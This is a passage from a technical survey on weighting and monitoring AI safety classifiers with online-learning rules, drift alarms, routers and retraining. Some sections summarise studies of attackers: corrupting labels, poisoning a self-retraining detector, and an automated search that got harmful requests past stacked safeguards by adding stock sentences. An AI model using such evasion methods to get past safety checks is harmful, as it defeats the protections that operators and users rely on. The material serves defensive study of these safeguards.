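False labels change the comparator as well as the weights, because the detector that looks best in hindsight may be the one that agrees with the attacker. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, whose motivating case is malicious users, measure the tampering by C, the largest change to any expert's loss in each round, added up over all rounds. Each round's regret compares two losses, the aggregator's and the detector's, and tampering shifts each by at most that round's change. Therefore

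true regret ≤ observed regret + 2C

If the loss is the distance between score and label, a false label adds at most 1 to C, so 100 false labels raise the limit from 263 to 463. Rare subjects are the cheapest to corrupt. Twenty false labels can add 40 to the regret on the biology detector's 200 items, or 0.2 per item. Log loss is more fragile still. With scores limited to between 0.001 and 0.999, one false label can add up to 13.8 nats, about ten times the guarantee for the whole run. (Honest labelling errors can do similar damage when they match a detector's blind spot.)

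Amir and colleagues show that Hedge with a falling learning rate has regret of order (ln N)/Δ + C, however long the run, when the true losses are independent draws and the best detector leads by Δ on average. The rule works without being given C. No rule can avoid the second term, because an attacker can hide all differences between the detectors for the first C rounds. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, gives a smaller bound that grows with √C. That bound can't apply to losses under the true labels, which are the ones that matter here, because an attacker can make regret on those losses grow in proportion to C.

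### Failures that all the detectors share

Combining detectors works best when they fail on different items. If two detectors miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the fraction that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 20%, both miss 4% when their misses are independent and 13.6% when ρ is 0.6.

Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose seven safeguards refused so many harmless prompts when stacked, point out that this formula applies only when both safeguards see the same input. They separate three questions that studies of "diversity" tend to mix up:

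- Do the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker adapts the wording to each one separately?
- Do two safeguards miss the same prompt?
- How much gets past the whole stack when the attacker adapts to the stack?

They used 100 harmful requests and an automated search that tried to get past a given safeguard by putting different combinations of stock sentences in front of each request, leaving the request itself unchanged. They ran every search three times. They mainly targeted Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and repeated the tests on Llama 2.

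The safeguards do fail together, but mostly because some requests succeed easily whichever safeguard is in place. The highest correlation between two safeguards' misses was 0.646. Two runs of the same search against the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.620 in which requests succeeded, and the difference of 0.026 is well within the noise. Among the pairs without the guard model (a language model trained to classify prompts and replies), 71% of the correlation disappeared after accounting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model.

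When all the safeguards were tested on the same 800 attack prompts, the guard model blocked 786, one of the two activation probes blocked 30, and the other probe and a filter based on word likelihoods each blocked none. Without the guard model, 57% of attacks on the stack succeeded. The predicted rate was 47%, based on measuring the six remaining safeguards separately and counting the requests that got past all of them.

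The ranking of the safeguards also depended on the attacker. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the search, but 19% from a language model that rewrote its own requests and made about a thirtieth as many attempts. Adding a system prompt that encourages refusals gave no protection against the search but was the best safeguard against the rewriting model, letting through 7%. An aggregator trained on traffic from the search would therefore have favoured the wrong safeguard against the rewriting model. Fixed-share can adapt to this kind of change if it receives labels.

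It can't repair a failure that every detector shares. If all the awake detectors give a harmful item the same low score, its label leaves their weights unchanged, so the next such item gets through too. In the six-safeguard stack, an attack succeeded only if all six let it through, so no reweighting of their decisions would have stopped those 57%. (Both target models are small and old by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to newer systems.)

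### An aggregator that can abstain

An aggregator that is allowed to abstain can do so when its best detectors abstain. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, study a stream of items drawn independently from one distribution, into which an attacker inserts any number of other items. The labels are always correct. Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the system only if the attacker did not insert the item.

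One component of their method combines experts that each predict "harmful" or "harmless", or abstain. (The paper's labels are 0 and 1.) An abstaining expert counts towards both labels, so the support for "harmful" is the total weight of the experts that don't predict "harmless", and vice versa. The aggregator abstains when the experts predicting "harmful" and those predicting "harmless" each hold less than a fraction κ of the total weight. Otherwise it chooses the label with more support. The weights change as follows.

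- After an abstention, the experts that did make a prediction have their weights multiplied by 1 + γ, where γ is a small constant.
- After a prediction, the experts that were wrong have their weights halved.

This rule abstains when the experts that make a prediction have little total weight, as happens when an attacker gets the good detectors to abstain and only one with a poor record still predicts. It also abstains when every expert does. Disagreement alone doesn't make it abstain, so it still makes a prediction if half the weight is on each label.

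The guarantee compares the aggregator with any expert that makes at most M mistakes. With L experts, let R = 1 + ln L + M ln 2 and set γ = R/(2κT).

- When the aggregator makes a mistake, at least a fraction κ of the weight was wrong. Halving it shrinks the total weight by at least κ/2.
- When the aggregator abstains, less than 2κ of the weight made a prediction, so the reward raises the total by a factor of less than 1 + 2κγ. Over T rounds, the rewards multiply the total by at most e^R.
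- The good expert's weight starts at 1/L, halves at most M times and can't exceed the total. This limits how often the total can shrink, and how often the expert can earn a reward.

The aggregator therefore makes at most 4R/κ mistakes and abstains at most 8κT more times than the good expert. Both limits hold against an attacker who reacts to every decision. The table shows these limits for four detectors and 100,000 items, assuming the best detector makes ten mistakes and a review takes 30 seconds.

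| κ | Limit on mistakes | Limit on extra abstentions | Hours of review for these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7,454 | 4,000 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 3,727 | 8,000 | 67 |
| 0.05 | 745 | 40,000 | 333 |

These worst-case limits are loose, but some trade-off is unavoidable. Blanchard and colleagues prove that when the distribution of ordinary items is unknown, an attacker can force mistakes plus wrongful abstentions to grow as √(dT), where d measures how flexible the set of possible labelling rules is. Their full algorithms match this rate when the attacker fixes the inserted items in advance, but when the attacker reacts, they come close only for sets of rules with extra structure. The full algorithms would typically take time exponential in d, though combining four existing detectors takes little computation.

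### What an abstention costs

In the theory, abstaining on an attacker's item adds no loss. But if abstaining means sending the item to a human reviewer, it takes the reviewer's time. The bound limits only the abstentions beyond the good expert's own, and an attacker can send any number of items on which that expert abstains. At about 30 seconds each, ten thousand of them would take 83 hours to review. Once the queue is full, the system must either hold new items, which delays ordinary users, or let them through, which gives the attacker what they wanted. Limiting reviews per account and holding the rest puts more of the delay on the sender who caused it, at least until the attacker opens more accounts.

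Another problem is that reviewers label the items on which the system abstains, and this rule's update for those items needs only a record of which detectors made a prediction. The update does need a label when the system decides an item by itself, so some review time has to go to random audits of those items.

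## What have tests of these rules shown?

Most experiments with these rules come from forecasting, where forecasters learn the true outcome of every prediction and nobody is trying to deceive them. Of the experiments described here, only AEGIS combined harm detectors, and its detectors never abstained.

### Hedge on harm detectors

For AEGIS, Ghosh and colleagues ran Hedge on three detectors, two of them versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama Guard and the third a 43-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. They tested it one item at a time on a set of 1,680 that OpenAI had published for testing moderation, with labels from GPT-4. At the learning rate they used, 0.05, and with losses between 0 and 1, the expected regret against the best single detector is at most about 32 over the whole set, or 0.019 per item.

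Ghosh and colleagues also claim that the system can adapt to changing data, new safety policies and new attacks. The regret bound doesn't cover this, since it compares the system with one fixed detector. Their evidence is a set of plots from a single dataset, and they didn't deliberately change the traffic or the detectors. They acknowledge that Hedge may adapt "very slowly" if the leading detector gets worse.

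Their separate tests of the detectors show that the best one depends on the data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the detector flags. ToxicChat is a set of conversations between real users and a chatbot.

| Detector | OpenAI's data | ToxicChat | AEGIS test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, ambiguous items count as safe | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
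| Llama Guard, ambiguous items count as unsafe | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Nvidia's 43-billion-parameter model | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The more permissive Llama Guard is the best of the three on two datasets and the worst on the third, probably because the datasets use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. A stream that began with the AEGIS data and then switched to OpenAI's would have directly tested the claim about adaptation.

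Using GPT-4 as the labeller is another weakness. On a separate set of 100 prompts about severe harms, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time and the three detectors 97 to 100%. When GPT-4 disagreed with a detector on prompts like these, GPT-4 would usually be wrong, but the detector would lose weight.

A second version of the rule adds an amount to every detector's weight after each update. Ghosh and colleagues ran it with a learning rate of 0.26, averaged the results over 20 trials, and report that it does better when the best detector changes. They describe the amount as random, but their formula adds 0.98 to every weight in every round. The effect is similar to that of fixed-share, because a detector with little weight regains some after each update.

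However, the addition is so large that the rule can't settle on the best detector. Suppose each detector is wrong on a fixed fraction p of items, at random, with a loss of 1 for each mistake. Its average weight stops changing when the expected reduction equals the addition:

weight × p × (1 − e^(−0.26)) = 0.98

This gives a weight of about 4.3/p, where p is the share of items a detector gets wrong. If the three detectors are wrong on 20%, 25% and 30% of items, the system picks them about 41%, 32% and 27% of the time. It is then wrong on about 24% of items however long it runs, compared with 20% for the best detector. Adding a random amount with the same average for every detector would give similar proportions. Ghosh and colleagues report that both versions approach the best detector over time, which is hard to reconcile with the formula for this version unless their code differed from it.

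To save computation, Ghosh and colleagues propose short adaptation phases with labels, each followed by a much longer phase in which only the leading detector runs. A short phase may not be enough to find the leader. With a learning rate of 0.05, if one detector's loss is 0.1 lower per item than another's, its relative weight grows only 2.7 times over 200 labels. If the best detector changes just after the phase ends, the system keeps using the wrong one until the next phase, unless the people monitoring it intervene. Ghosh and colleagues tested jailbreaks only on individual detectors and left attacks on the combined system for later work.

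### Forecasters that abstain

The electricity experiments by Devaine and colleagues are a fuller test, because their forecasters abstain and the best forecaster changes. The Slovakian data contain 35 forecasters' predictions of demand between 11:00 and noon on 1,095 days. The French data contain 24 forecasters' half-hourly predictions on 320 days, or 15,360 rounds. Twelve of the French forecasters abstain throughout the summer, and eight others abstain when engineers expect them to do badly, such as near public holidays.

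The table gives root mean square errors, the square root of the average squared error. The weighting rules have two figures, one with the constant settings that were best in hindsight and one with settings that a program chose during the run.

| Method | Slovakia (MW), hindsight | Slovakia, during run | France (GW), hindsight | France, during run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of awake forecasters | – | 31.1 | – | 0.724 |
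| Best single forecaster | 30.4 | – | 0.782 | – |
| Best fixed mixture | 29.2 | – | 0.683 | – |
| Sleeping-expert weighting | 30.5 | 30.7 | 0.718 | 0.724 |
| Sleeping-expert weighting, gradient version | 28.2 | 28.4 | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| Fixed-share | 27.0 | 27.8 | 0.632 | 0.658 |
| Fixed-share, gradient version | 27.2 | 28.5 | 0.598 | 0.623 |

(The sleeping-expert rule here is the version that uses the aggregator's loss as the benchmark. For the best French mixture, Devaine and colleagues also give a figure of 0.696.)

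With settings chosen during the run, fixed-share's error was about 9% lower than that of sleeping-expert weighting in both countries. The gradient version brought a similar improvement without sharing. It gives a forecaster more weight if moving the combined forecast towards that forecaster's own would have reduced the error. For example, if the combined forecast is too high, a forecaster that is much too low gains weight. The benchmark is therefore the best mixture of forecasters rather than the best single forecaster. Using both methods together gave the lowest error in France but no further gain over fixed-share alone in Slovakia.

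Fixed-share's error was still far higher than that of the best sequence of forecasters chosen in hindsight. In Slovakia, the best sequence with at most 50 changes had an error of 23.1 MW, and the best with at most 200 had 15.2 MW. Much of that gap is probably luck that no rule could have predicted, since picking the best forecaster every day gave 9.4 MW.

The best single French forecaster looks worse than the equal average partly because the specialised forecasters made predictions at harder times. Detectors that skip hard items have the opposite problem, since they are scored only on easier ones.

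These results are good evidence for sharing weight, but weaker evidence about how to handle a sleeping forecaster's weight. Devaine and colleagues used the version of fixed-share that gives all of a sleeper's weight to the forecasters still awake, and didn't compare it with one that preserves the sleeper's record.

The French experiment also included a delay, because the system had to issue forecasts at noon for the next 24 hours using weights from the last update. Fixed-share's gradient version was clearly better than the best fixed mixture from noon to 21:00, but slightly worse between 6:00 and noon the next day. The time of day may explain some of this, but the pattern is what we would expect if weights that follow recent performance go out of date quickly.

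### Learning rates in practice

The learning rates that theory recommends did badly. For sleeping-expert weighting on the Slovakian data, the theoretical rate was about 0.00000008, while the best rate in hindsight was 0.000004, 50 times higher. Near the theoretical rate, the rule was no better than an equal average. Setting the rate too high also increased the error, from 30.5 MW at 0.000004 to 32.7 MW at 0.0001.

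The theoretical rate is so low because it is inversely proportional to the largest possible loss. Demand could reach 1,020 MW, so the largest possible squared error was about a million, but the typical error was about 30 MW, or 900 when squared. The rate was therefore set for losses about a thousand times larger than the usual ones, and the weights hardly moved.

A harm-screening system could have the same problem if its operator weights a miss 100 times as heavily as a false alarm. With four detectors and 100,000 items, the theoretical learning rate for bounded losses would fall from 0.0105 to 0.000105. A detector whose loss was lower by 0.1 on each of 10,000 items would then gain only 11% in relative weight. Log loss avoids this because its rate, η = 1, doesn't depend on the length of the run or the largest possible loss.

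Devaine and colleagues tuned the rates with a method they credit to Vivien Mallet. It runs one copy of the aggregator for each setting on a grid, and in each round it uses the copy with the lowest total loss so far. In the French experiment, the grid could start from a single learning rate. Whenever the method selected the highest rate on the grid, it added rates two, four and eight times as high, and it extended the lower end in the same way. The share rate came from a fixed list of eight values between 0 and 1.

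This method has no regret guarantee, but for fixed-share it came within 3 to 5% of the best settings in hindsight. Combining copies with different share rates through a second layer of exponential weights did about as well on the French data, as long as the learning rates in both layers were suitable. An operator can use either method on logged scores. One label gives the loss of every copy, so trying more settings doesn't require more labels. With only a few labels on a rare subject, though, the copy with the lowest loss may have been lucky.

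The best share rate was also much higher than in the running example. For ordinary fixed-share on the Slovakian data it was 0.2, meaning each forecaster passes on a fifth of its weight every day. The rule therefore mostly follows the last few days, which suits electricity demand because a forecaster that did well yesterday is likely to do well today.

### Waking a forecaster only when it's needed

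Pfitzner and colleagues tested sleeping-expert weighting without a share step. They combined 11 temperature forecasts for 33 weather stations and 18 lead times, over 1,253 days. Four of the forecasts are deliberately extreme. One, for example, is set so that the actual temperature should fall below it only 10% of the time. These forecasts are poor on most days but can be the best during an unexpected cold spell. If they are always awake, they lose almost all their weight on ordinary days and can't regain it in time.

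The extreme forecasts therefore slept by default. A separate model, built from decision trees, predicted the error of the ordinary combined forecast. It woke the two cold forecasts if it predicted that the combined forecast would be at least 0.5°C too warm, and the two warm ones if it predicted at least 0.5°C too cold. The other seven forecasts were always awake.

| Method | Root mean square error (°C) | Error exceeded in 5% of cases (°C) |
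|---|---|---|
| All forecasts awake | 1.24 | 2.53 |
| Extreme forecasts asleep by default | 1.21 | 2.46 |
| Best fixed mixture in hindsight | 1.23 | 2.50 |

The improvement was small but fairly widespread. Sleeping significantly lowered the root mean square error for 36% of the combinations of station and lead time, and significantly raised it for none. It significantly reduced large errors for only 6%. Compared with the best fixed mixture, the sleeping version was significantly better for 31% and significantly worse for 23%.

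The trees were not very good at choosing when to wake the extreme forecasts, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Letting these forecasts sleep still helped, partly because the aggregator reduces the weight of a forecast that often wakes at the wrong time. A similarly imperfect filter for waking harm detectors could also help, provided a good general detector is always awake to cover the items the filter misjudges.

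It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from freezing the weights. The trees also use information that the original aggregator didn't have, such as how much the forecasts disagree and how they compare with the first observed temperature. An aggregator that used this information to correct its forecast directly might have improved as much. Pfitzner and colleagues also chose the trees' settings and the 0.5°C threshold using data from after the test period, which wouldn't be possible in live use.

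### Sharing when labels are late

In their anomaly-detection experiments, Dzhamtyrova and Maple combined 15 detectors, none of which abstained, and varied both the share rate and the label delay. As we saw earlier, sharing greatly improved the ranking of anomalies above ordinary points when labels were late. The total log loss is a better guide to choosing the share rate. The table shows it in thousands, and the lowest total for any single detector was 107.5.

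| Share rate | Immediate labels | 20 points late | 50 points late | 100 points late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1 | 61.1 | 95.3 | 106.2 |
| 0.01 | 11.8 | 36.3 | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| 0.05 | 19.9 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 78.0 |
| 0.10 | 28.4 | 42.6 | 58.3 | 76.4 |
| 0.30 | 56.8 | 64.2 | 73.7 | 84.6 |

The best rate in the table rises from 0.01 with immediate labels to 0.10 with a delay of 100. But the rule shares weight only once per batch of labels, so 0.10 per 100 points is about 0.001 per point.

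With immediate labels, the ranking was almost perfect at every share rate, but the log loss was nearly five times as high at a rate of 0.30 as at 0.01. A high share rate keeps a lot of weight on poor detectors, which can pull the scores towards the middle without changing their order much. The blocking threshold then has to move too, so an operator who changes the share rate should recheck it. The best threshold was 0.38 for one version of fixed-share, 0.24 for a version of Variable Share with a longer delay, and about 0.12 for the best single detector.

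Dzhamtyrova and Maple picked these thresholds in hindsight and compared the share rates, so a live system would probably do somewhat worse. The best share rate also depends on the measure. With a delay of 100, a rate of 0.30 had the best F1 score (0.650, compared with 0.584 for a rate of 0.10) but a higher log loss.

### How harm screening differs from forecasting

The finding that theoretical learning rates can be far too low is the most likely to carry over to harm classifiers, because it follows from simple arithmetic. The benefit of sharing should also carry over when a detector's accuracy changes and stays changed, as it might after a model update. Day-to-day changes made a share rate of 0.2 useful for electricity, but that benefit is less likely to carry over because consecutive messages are often unrelated.

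Averaging also helps less on each item for harm detectors than for forecasts of electricity demand or temperature. If one forecaster predicts 690 MW and another predicts 710, their average is exactly right when demand is 700. Part of the improvement in the electricity and temperature tests came from this kind of cancellation. Harm detectors' errors can't cancel this way, because the label is always 0 or 1 and so all their scores err in the same direction. On a harmful item, the average of 0.3 and 0.9 is worse than 0.9. An average can still beat each detector over many items if the detectors fail on different ones.

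Rare harms also make success harder to measure. Cano and Krawczyk study ensembles of classifiers for data streams that change over time. Their classifiers can abstain and also keep learning, so both the classifiers and their weights adapt. They examine whether to select and update classifiers by accuracy or by kappa, which corrects accuracy for the agreement expected by chance. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that calls everything harmless is 99.99% accurate but has a kappa of zero.

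The supply of labels is another major difference. The Slovakian test had an outcome for each of its 1,095 rounds. An operator who labels a random 2% of items would need about 55,000 items to collect as many labels. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) describe a similar shortage in computer security in *Learn to Adapt*. They estimate that analysts would need to work eight continuous hours a day to label even 0.01% of web data by hand.

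They also point out that most research on changing data assumes nobody is causing the changes on purpose. In their threat model, an attacker gradually feeds misleading samples to a system that retrains itself, so that it comes to accept malicious items as normal. None of the forecasting tests includes an attack like this.

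## How do drift alarms, routers and retraining compare?

Online weighting can only choose among the detectors an operator already has, so it works only if at least one of them recognises the harm. Two recent tests suggest that detectors often miss harm outside the subjects they were built for.

### How detectors fail outside their scope

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four dedicated harm classifiers and six general-purpose language models on the same items, about 200 from each of several public benchmarks, half of them harmful. All four dedicated classifiers raised fewer false alarms than the general models, which flagged 32.9% of harmless items on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma, another open classifier, missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the classifier missed most of the harmful items in a benchmark that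 covers fourteen.

Some of those misses should have been abstentions. ShieldGemma labels a harm outside its four types "safe", and an aggregator would count that label as evidence. The operator should put ShieldGemma to sleep on such items, but first needs a way to tell what an item is about.

The subject matters even when a detector nominally covers it. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a test of six open classifiers on 33 dangerous biology tasks and 40 legitimate ones. The classifier that caught the most dangerous tasks, 76%, also refused 55% of the legitimate ones. Another gave the legitimate tasks higher danger scores on average. LatchBio built the benchmark and argues for uninterrupted biological research, so it has an interest in showing that classifiers refuse too much. The test is also small, and several of the classifiers weren't designed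 for the subject. Still, reweighting six detectors like these would not produce a good one. (One of them sometimes answered long genetic sequences with repetitive nonsense, which an operator should treat as an abstention.)

### Alarms that watch the scores

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an alarm that uses only a detector's scores, which are available immediately, whereas labels may take days. The alarm keeps the first 100 scores as a reference and compares them with the latest 100. For every cutoff, it calculates the share of each set that falls below it, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 90% of the reference scores but only 50% of the recent ones are below 0.2, for example, the gap is at least 0.4. Leong set the alarm level by running the procedure on 50 streams without a shift and choosing a gap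 that about 97% of them never exceeded.

The main test had 800 runs, with four detectors, five kinds of shift and two window sizes. Each run switched from 500 harmless prompts to 300 shifted ones, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm fired after the switch and stayed quiet on a matching stream without one. The average delay with a window of 100 was about 40 items. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which also withdraws some earlier claims.)

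Real traffic rarely turns from harmless to mostly harmful all at once. In a simulation where only 20% of items changed, the same alarm needed about 365 items to detect the change. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations until they cross a limit, could detect a change in only 4% of items, but it needed about 930 items to do so. When Leong mixed ordinary, harmless traffic from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

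A score alarm tracks the detectors' scores, not their accuracy. Tax season could trigger it even if every detector works as well as before, and it would miss a new threat that the detectors score like ordinary messages.

### Recalibrating after an alarm

Leong's system responds to an alarm by changing when a detector abstains. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. With 300 labelled calibration items and a target of 90%, the standard version works as follows.

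1. For each calibration item, calculate the error, which is 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the true label.
2. Sort the errors and take the 271st smallest as the cutoff (271 is 90% of 301, rounded up).
3. For a new item, include every label whose error would be no greater than the cutoff.
4. Act on the result if the set has exactly one label. Otherwise abstain.

If new items resemble the calibration items, the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

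After a mix shift, the calibration items need different weights. If fraud rises from 5% to 15% of traffic, each fraud item should have a weight of 3 and every other item a weight of about 0.89. The cutoff then moves to the point where 90% of the weight lies below it. If the weights are exact and each kind of item is as likely to be harmful as before, this restores the 90% guarantee without any new labels. The method fails on a new threat because the calibration set contains no items of that kind to reweight.

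The weights aren't known in practice, so Leong estimated them by training a small model to tell old items from new ones using the detector's internal representation, which has hundreds or thousands of numbers per item. For three of the four detectors, the model separated old from new so completely that every calibration item got the same minimum weight, and the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the representation to 32 numbers helped. On a shift to published jailbreaks, the share of sets containing the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

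Those gains are hard to interpret. Leong's implementation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. A set with both labels is never wrong, so a system could reach 100% by abstaining on everything, and Leong didn't measure how often the implementation abstained.

### Estimating when a detector is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, use a detector's internal state to estimate whether its decision is wrong. They train one probe for items the detector allows and another for items it blocks, because the only possible error is a miss in the first case and a false alarm in the second. If the estimated chance of error exceeds 50%, the system reverses the decision. Across three detectors and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the detectors had let through. The false-alarm rate rose in three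 of the six combinations, in the worst case from 1.8% to 8.8%.

The same estimates drive an alarm, which fires when the number of suspect decisions stays above its usual level. To test it, Sandoval and Topcu held back ten categories of harm from the probes' training and added them one at a time to ordinary traffic. The new category's share of traffic rose steadily from 0 to 30% over 19,000 items. The alarm fired in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. By then about 7,300 items had passed since the share began to rise, including about 420 from the new category.

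There were also 14 false alarms in 90 runs on clean traffic. A simple alarm on the detector's scores, similar to Leong's, also caught all 100 campaigns. It fired slightly later, at a share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms in the clean runs. As an alarm, the simpler method looks at least as good.

After an alarm, reviewers label 300 items and the system retrains the probes, up to four times. The system tests each version on a separate block of 300 labels. This brought 79 of 100 episodes back within 5 percentage points of the old miss and false-alarm rates, using a median of 600 labels. A language model stood in for the human reviewers. But the new probes caught more harmful items than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 episodes.

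When Sandoval and Topcu added several categories in succession, two later campaigns, one of them fraud, raised no alarm. The reference traffic already contained so many items from the earlier campaigns that the counts hardly changed. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody would have known whether the detector was missing the new items.

### Routers that read the item

A router is a model that takes an item as input and selects which detectors to rely on for it. An item's content affects how the online rules weight the detectors only by determining which ones are awake, so a router can make distinctions between items that those rules can't.

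Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *AID*, trained a model to set the detectors' weights separately for each item, using labelled examples from the operator's own domain and features that a language model extracts. This raised the AUC by 0.07 to 0.21 over the best single detector, with a median gain of 0.12. They also show that the design is optimal in a Neyman–Pearson setting, where the aim is to miss as few harmful items as possible at a given false-alarm rate. This result takes the distributions of harmful and harmless items as given, so it doesn't cover changes in them.

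RouteGuard, described in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), uses a router to choose which of five specialist guardrails check a conversation. The specialists cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. Each chosen specialist lists the violations it finds, and the system combines the lists. If the router chooses none, the system treats the conversation as safe.

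Mo and colleagues trained RouteGuard on about 20,600 labelled conversations. They tested it on held-back conversations from the same sources, then on conversations from two sources not used in training. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the largest version of RouteGuard and two single classifiers trained on the same data.

| System | Harmful or not, known sources | Harmful or not, new sources | Type of harm, known sources | Type of harm, new sources |
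|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 91.5 | 66.3 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 70.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 71.8 | 23.1 |

RouteGuard did much better on new sources than Qwen3Guard, the model family it is built from. But Llama Guard, which has no router, was almost as good at telling harmful items from harmless ones. RouteGuard's clearest advantage over Llama Guard was in naming the type of harm, which matters less to an operator who only needs to block the item.

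A router also adds its own mistakes. If it fails to send 5% of fraud attempts to the fraud specialist, and the specialist misses 10% of those it receives, the system misses 14.5% of all fraud attempts. The sleeping-expert guarantee wouldn't cover items that the router sent to no specialist, so the system would still need a general detector that is always awake.

### Retraining the detectors

Retraining can teach a detector to recognise a harm that every classifier in the pool misses. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a system for moderating toxic comments, monitors several signals, including the wording of comments, the share of attacks on identity groups and the model's uncertainty. If any signal crosses its limit, the system retrains a small part of the model on 800 labelled examples, chosen mainly from toxic comments the model would probably miss and harmless ones it would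 probably flag.

The share of toxic comments caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8% on later comments from the same source, and from 71.1% to 85.2% on a much harder dataset. The monitor for overall changes in wording did not fire either time. Other monitors did, but one of them counts missed toxic comments, so it needs true labels.

The results are weaker than they look. Xin and colleagues reset the updated model's threshold on the new data, aiming to catch 85% of toxic comments, but kept the old model's threshold, which was set on the old data. Part of the gain on the harder dataset may come from the threshold alone. On that dataset, F1 averaged over the two classes rose only from 0.533 to 0.534. Choosing the 800 examples and setting the threshold also required a labelled pool of 3,000.

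The comparison with 800 randomly chosen examples also has inconsistent figures. Dividing the share of all comments that are toxic and missed by the miss rate should give the share that are toxic. On the first dataset, this gives half for the old model and the targeted update, but a third for the random update. These results can't all describe the same test set, so the advantage of targeted examples is uncertain.

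A production system from the security company Sangfor needs fewer human labels (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*). Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, then language models write and check about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples. The system keeps the samples that the current detector classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus some easy ones. It then trains a new detector from the base model on everything kept so far, and releases it only if F1 reaches 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

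One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. On requests for help with gambling, F1 rose from 60.0 to 98.6 in the round devoted to them. Sangfor reports closing 14 of 15 new threats this way in two months. The exception was an attack in a language that the sample-writing models handle poorly. These are the company's figures for its own product, and the times exclude the period before somebody confirms the threat.

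That qualification matters because detecting a new threat can be the hard part. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when inputs look unlike its training data. Two new categories of misinformation never triggered retraining, because the text looked ordinary.

### What each remedy assumes, costs and proves

The table compares these remedies with online weighting. It lists the labels each method needs after a change and, for the router, the large training set it also needs at the start.

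| Remedy | Assumption about the change | New labels | Reaction time | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online weighting | Some available detector still does well | About 20 in the fixed-share example | As soon as those labels arrive | Regret bounds for every sequence |
| Score alarm | The scores change | None | About 40 to 930 items | No detection guarantee for the version tested |
| Conformal reweighting | Only the mix of items changes | None | After an alarm and enough new items to estimate the weights | 90% coverage with exact weights |
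| Retraining error probes | The detector's internal state still distinguishes the harm | Median 600 | After an alarm and an audit | No guarantee of repair |
| Router with a new specialist | Later items resemble the training data | About 4,100 for the router, plus the specialist's own | After training both | Optimality for fixed distributions in one design |
| Retraining a detector | Somebody can supply examples of the harm | 30 to 3,000 | 16 to 24 hours after confirmation at Sangfor | No guarantee |

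(The router's 4,100 is a fifth of RouteGuard's training set, the share that Mo and colleagues used to update it.)

Only online weighting has a guarantee that holds however traffic changes, but the guarantee can hold even while every request of a new kind gets through. Retraining could fix that in a day but has no guarantee. If a different existing detector has become the best one, retraining is slower and more expensive than online weighting, which would need only 20 labels to shift the weight to that detector.

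Retraining can also make the weights out of date. A detector rebuilt from its base model may give different scores on every subject, so its old record no longer describes it. It is safer to add the new version as an extra detector and keep the old one until labels show which is better.

### A proposal: let alarms direct the audits

An operator could use alarms to decide how many items to audit, and update the detector weights using only the labels from those audits. This proposal is untested here. Sandoval and Topcu's experiment is the closest of those above, but it uses labels to retrain probes instead of updating detector weights.

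Suppose 500 of a system's 10,000 daily items are about fraud. Fixed-share keeps a separate pair of weights for the fraud detector and the general detector's fraud copy, with a share rate of 0.0001. The fraud detector has almost all the weight when a model update damages it, raising its log loss to 0.5 per item above the general detector's. The two weights become equal after about 19 labels. The table shows how long that takes if reviewers label items immediately.

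| Audit plan | Fraud items until the weights draw level | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random 2% of items | 950 | 1.9 days |
| Alarm after 40 fraud items, then label all of them | 59 | 2.8 hours |
| Alarm after 365 fraud items, then label all of them | 384 | 18 hours |

The delays of 40 and 365 are Leong's figures for a complete change and for a change in 20% of items, so they are only rough guides here. For a change in 4% of items, the alarm would be nearly useless, because the alarm took 930 items to fire and a 2% audit would collect about 19 labels from that many items.

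While reviewers label every fraud item, fixed-share's interval guarantee limits its regret against the better of the two detectors to about 9.2 nats. The earlier bound on expected regret over all items, labelled or not, assumed a constant audit rate, so it no longer applies to the whole run. A false alarm adds fifty unnecessary labels, which take only about 25 minutes, and does not itself change the weights.

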